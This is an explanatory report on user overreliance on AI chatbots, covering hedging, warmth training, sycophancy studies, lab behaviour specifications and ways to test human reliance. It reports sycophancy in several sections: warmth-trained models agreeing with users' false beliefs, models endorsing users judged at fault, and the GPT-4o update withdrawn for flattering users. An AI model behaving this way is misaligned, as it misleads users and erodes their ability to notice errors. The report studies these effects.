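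Developers can train a model with Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method described in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, to make its hedges match its confidence more closely. The paper also describes a 2025 finding that models explain probabilities less often when the situation is more severe or the user sounds anxious. A model that hedges better on a trivia test may therefore not hedge better when a frightened person asks about a symptom.

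Even accurate information about uncertainty can discourage users from checking an AI's answer. In the *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* experiment, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less when the display showed the AI's uncertainty about the relations in its answer. They seem to have relied on the displayed uncertainty instead of consulting other sources.

Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid hedges. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the system again (2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for those who saw none), though both groups rated it about equally trustworthy.

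### Training a model to be warm

Many developers want their models to sound warm as well as competent. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training models to be warm makes them less accurate. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to be warmer, while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten replies, and asked the original and warm versions the same questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

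The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the subject. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points when the question included a false belief, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." (The paper's summary gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which are well above the average for plain questions.) The researchers' own summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026), gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models say this is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

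Further tests suggest that warmth itself was responsible. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the changes in error rates ranged from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 3. Apart from the smallest, the warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so training hadn't simply damaged them. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), also reported that merely instructing two models to be warm increased errors, though less consistently.

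However, the researchers counted "validating language" as part of warmth, along with empathy and an informal tone. A model that learns to validate people may well learn to agree with their mistakes, so validation may cause some of the extra errors. A developer could test this by training one model to be kind without validating what users say, and another to validate them in a neutral tone. The researchers say only that warmth and accuracy may not be independent "by default", so it may be possible to train a model in a way that protects both.

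There is also a good case for warmth. Someone with an embarrassing symptom may describe it more fully to a chatbot that doesn't seem to judge them, and a grieving person may want comfort more than information. People may also be more willing to follow good advice from a friendly source. Suppose a plain model is right 80% of the time and people follow 60% of its advice, while a warm one is right 73% of the time and people follow 75%. Out of 100 pieces of advice from each, people would follow about 55 good ones and 20 bad ones from the warm model, compared with 48 good and 12 bad from the plain one. The warm model would be better only where following good advice helps slightly more than following bad advice hurts. That may be true of advice to exercise more, but is less likely for advice about drug doses.

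Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that warm models make more errors. They did not measure how people responded to the models' answers, so their results don't show whether users follow more of these errors.

### Agreement that users prefer

The effects of sycophancy on people are easier to study, because researchers can have a model take a user's side or decline to. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) began by measuring sycophancy in 11 models, which endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did. It also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts were all chosen because other members had voted that the writer was at fault, but the models responded that the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

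They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, people imagined themselves in a conflict like those on Reddit and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the other, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. All ratings were on a seven-point scale.

| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
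| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People also rated the sycophantic answers about 9% better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The effects on their judgment remained after the researchers accounted for personality and attitudes to AI, so sycophancy doesn't only affect unusually gullible people.

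In the real conflicts, though, nobody knew who was at fault, so some people who became surer of themselves may have been right, and some who became more willing to apologise may have done nothing wrong. The experiments compared a model that took the user's side with one that didn't, and had no group without AI, so the second model may have caused part of the difference by making people doubt themselves. People also reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they did.

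If users score agreeable answers higher, a company that trains its model on those scores will make it more agreeable. People who are wrong will then find it harder to notice, because the model they ask for a second opinion will be more likely to agree with them.

### What the laboratories ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and the documents largely agree on confidence and sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec says models should express uncertainty where it would matter to the user. It ranks a confident right answer best, declining to answer in the middle, and a confident wrong answer worst. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution says its model, Claude, should be calibrated, meaning no more or less confident than the evidence warrants. Both documents say models should not be sycophantic.

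OpenAI's 2025 text and Anthropic's approach dependence slightly differently. OpenAI's focuses on emotional reliance and users' ties to other people. Anthropic's standard is whether users would approve of their reliance if they thought about it, so someone who wants working code need not learn to write it. That standard is sensible but hard to test, because a person who unknowingly relies on wrong answers would probably approve.

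Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher note that OpenAI also aims to make its models "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants its models to have a "warm relationship" with users. The researchers' results suggest that a company can't assume these aims are compatible with its aims for honesty.

A published rule is weak evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI's guidelines already warned against sycophancy when the company released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The update flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy, and that its tests before release had not specifically tracked sycophancy. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested included some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the problem was not confined to one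 update or company.

### Testing people as well as models

Most evidence for better training concerns what models write. Penalties for errors can make a model decline more often, and Faithful Uncertainty Tuning improves its hedges, but a user may ignore the hedges or guess when the model declines. The experiments that measured people's reliance mostly used hedges researchers had inserted by hand or refusals they had scheduled. These experiments show how people might respond to a better-trained model if training puts hedges and refusals in the right places.

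Ibrahim and colleagues argue that developers should make measuring overreliance central to their work. Before releasing a new version of a model, a company could randomly give people the old or the new version and ask them questions with known answers. The test would need to include enough wrong answers from each version to show how often people followed them. The company would also have to count the right answers that people rejected, as in tests of warnings and interface designs.

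Averages could hide important differences between users. In the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, the selective AI made self-rated experts more receptive and, if anything, made others less so. A company that looked only at the average would have seen little change. The company would also need to test people over weeks, because they may learn to ignore frequent hedges or come to trust a model that has helped them before.

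### When errors become rare

As models improve, users have better reason to rely on them and fewer chances to practise catching their mistakes. Someone who asks five questions a day would get about one wrong answer a day from a model that is right 80% of the time, and about one every 20 days from a model that is right 99% of the time. Staying alert for errors that rare would be hard, and often not worth the effort.

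People would usually still be better off with the better model. Suppose that users catch half of the first model's errors and none of the second's. Out of 1,000 answers, they would follow 100 wrong ones from the first model and 10 from the second. Relying on the better model would do more harm only if the errors people followed were, on average, more than ten times as serious. That could happen if people used it for decisions they would never have trusted to the weaker one.

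People who rely on a chatbot may also lose the skills they need to notice its errors. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that few people worry about losing speed at mental arithmetic, because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. Chatbots are less reliable, and people use them for broad skills such as reasoning and writing, which they also need to judge a chatbot's answers. The reason for concern is clearer than how much ability people actually lose.

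Hedges become less useful as errors become rarer, unless the hedges also become more precise. If a model that was right 99% of the time hedged at the rates Sadi and colleagues found, then in every 1,000 answers it would hedge about 110 right ones and only two or three wrong ones. A user who checked every hedged answer would still miss seven or eight errors, and most people would soon stop checking because almost all the hedged answers would be correct.

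Airport security has a similar problem, because screeners almost never see a real bomb. Some X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons into scans of real luggage, then immediately show the screener which ones were fake. An employer could do the same for staff who review a model's work, by adding known errors to some of the answers and revealing each one before anyone acts on it. This would give staff practice at catching mistakes and show the employer how many they miss.
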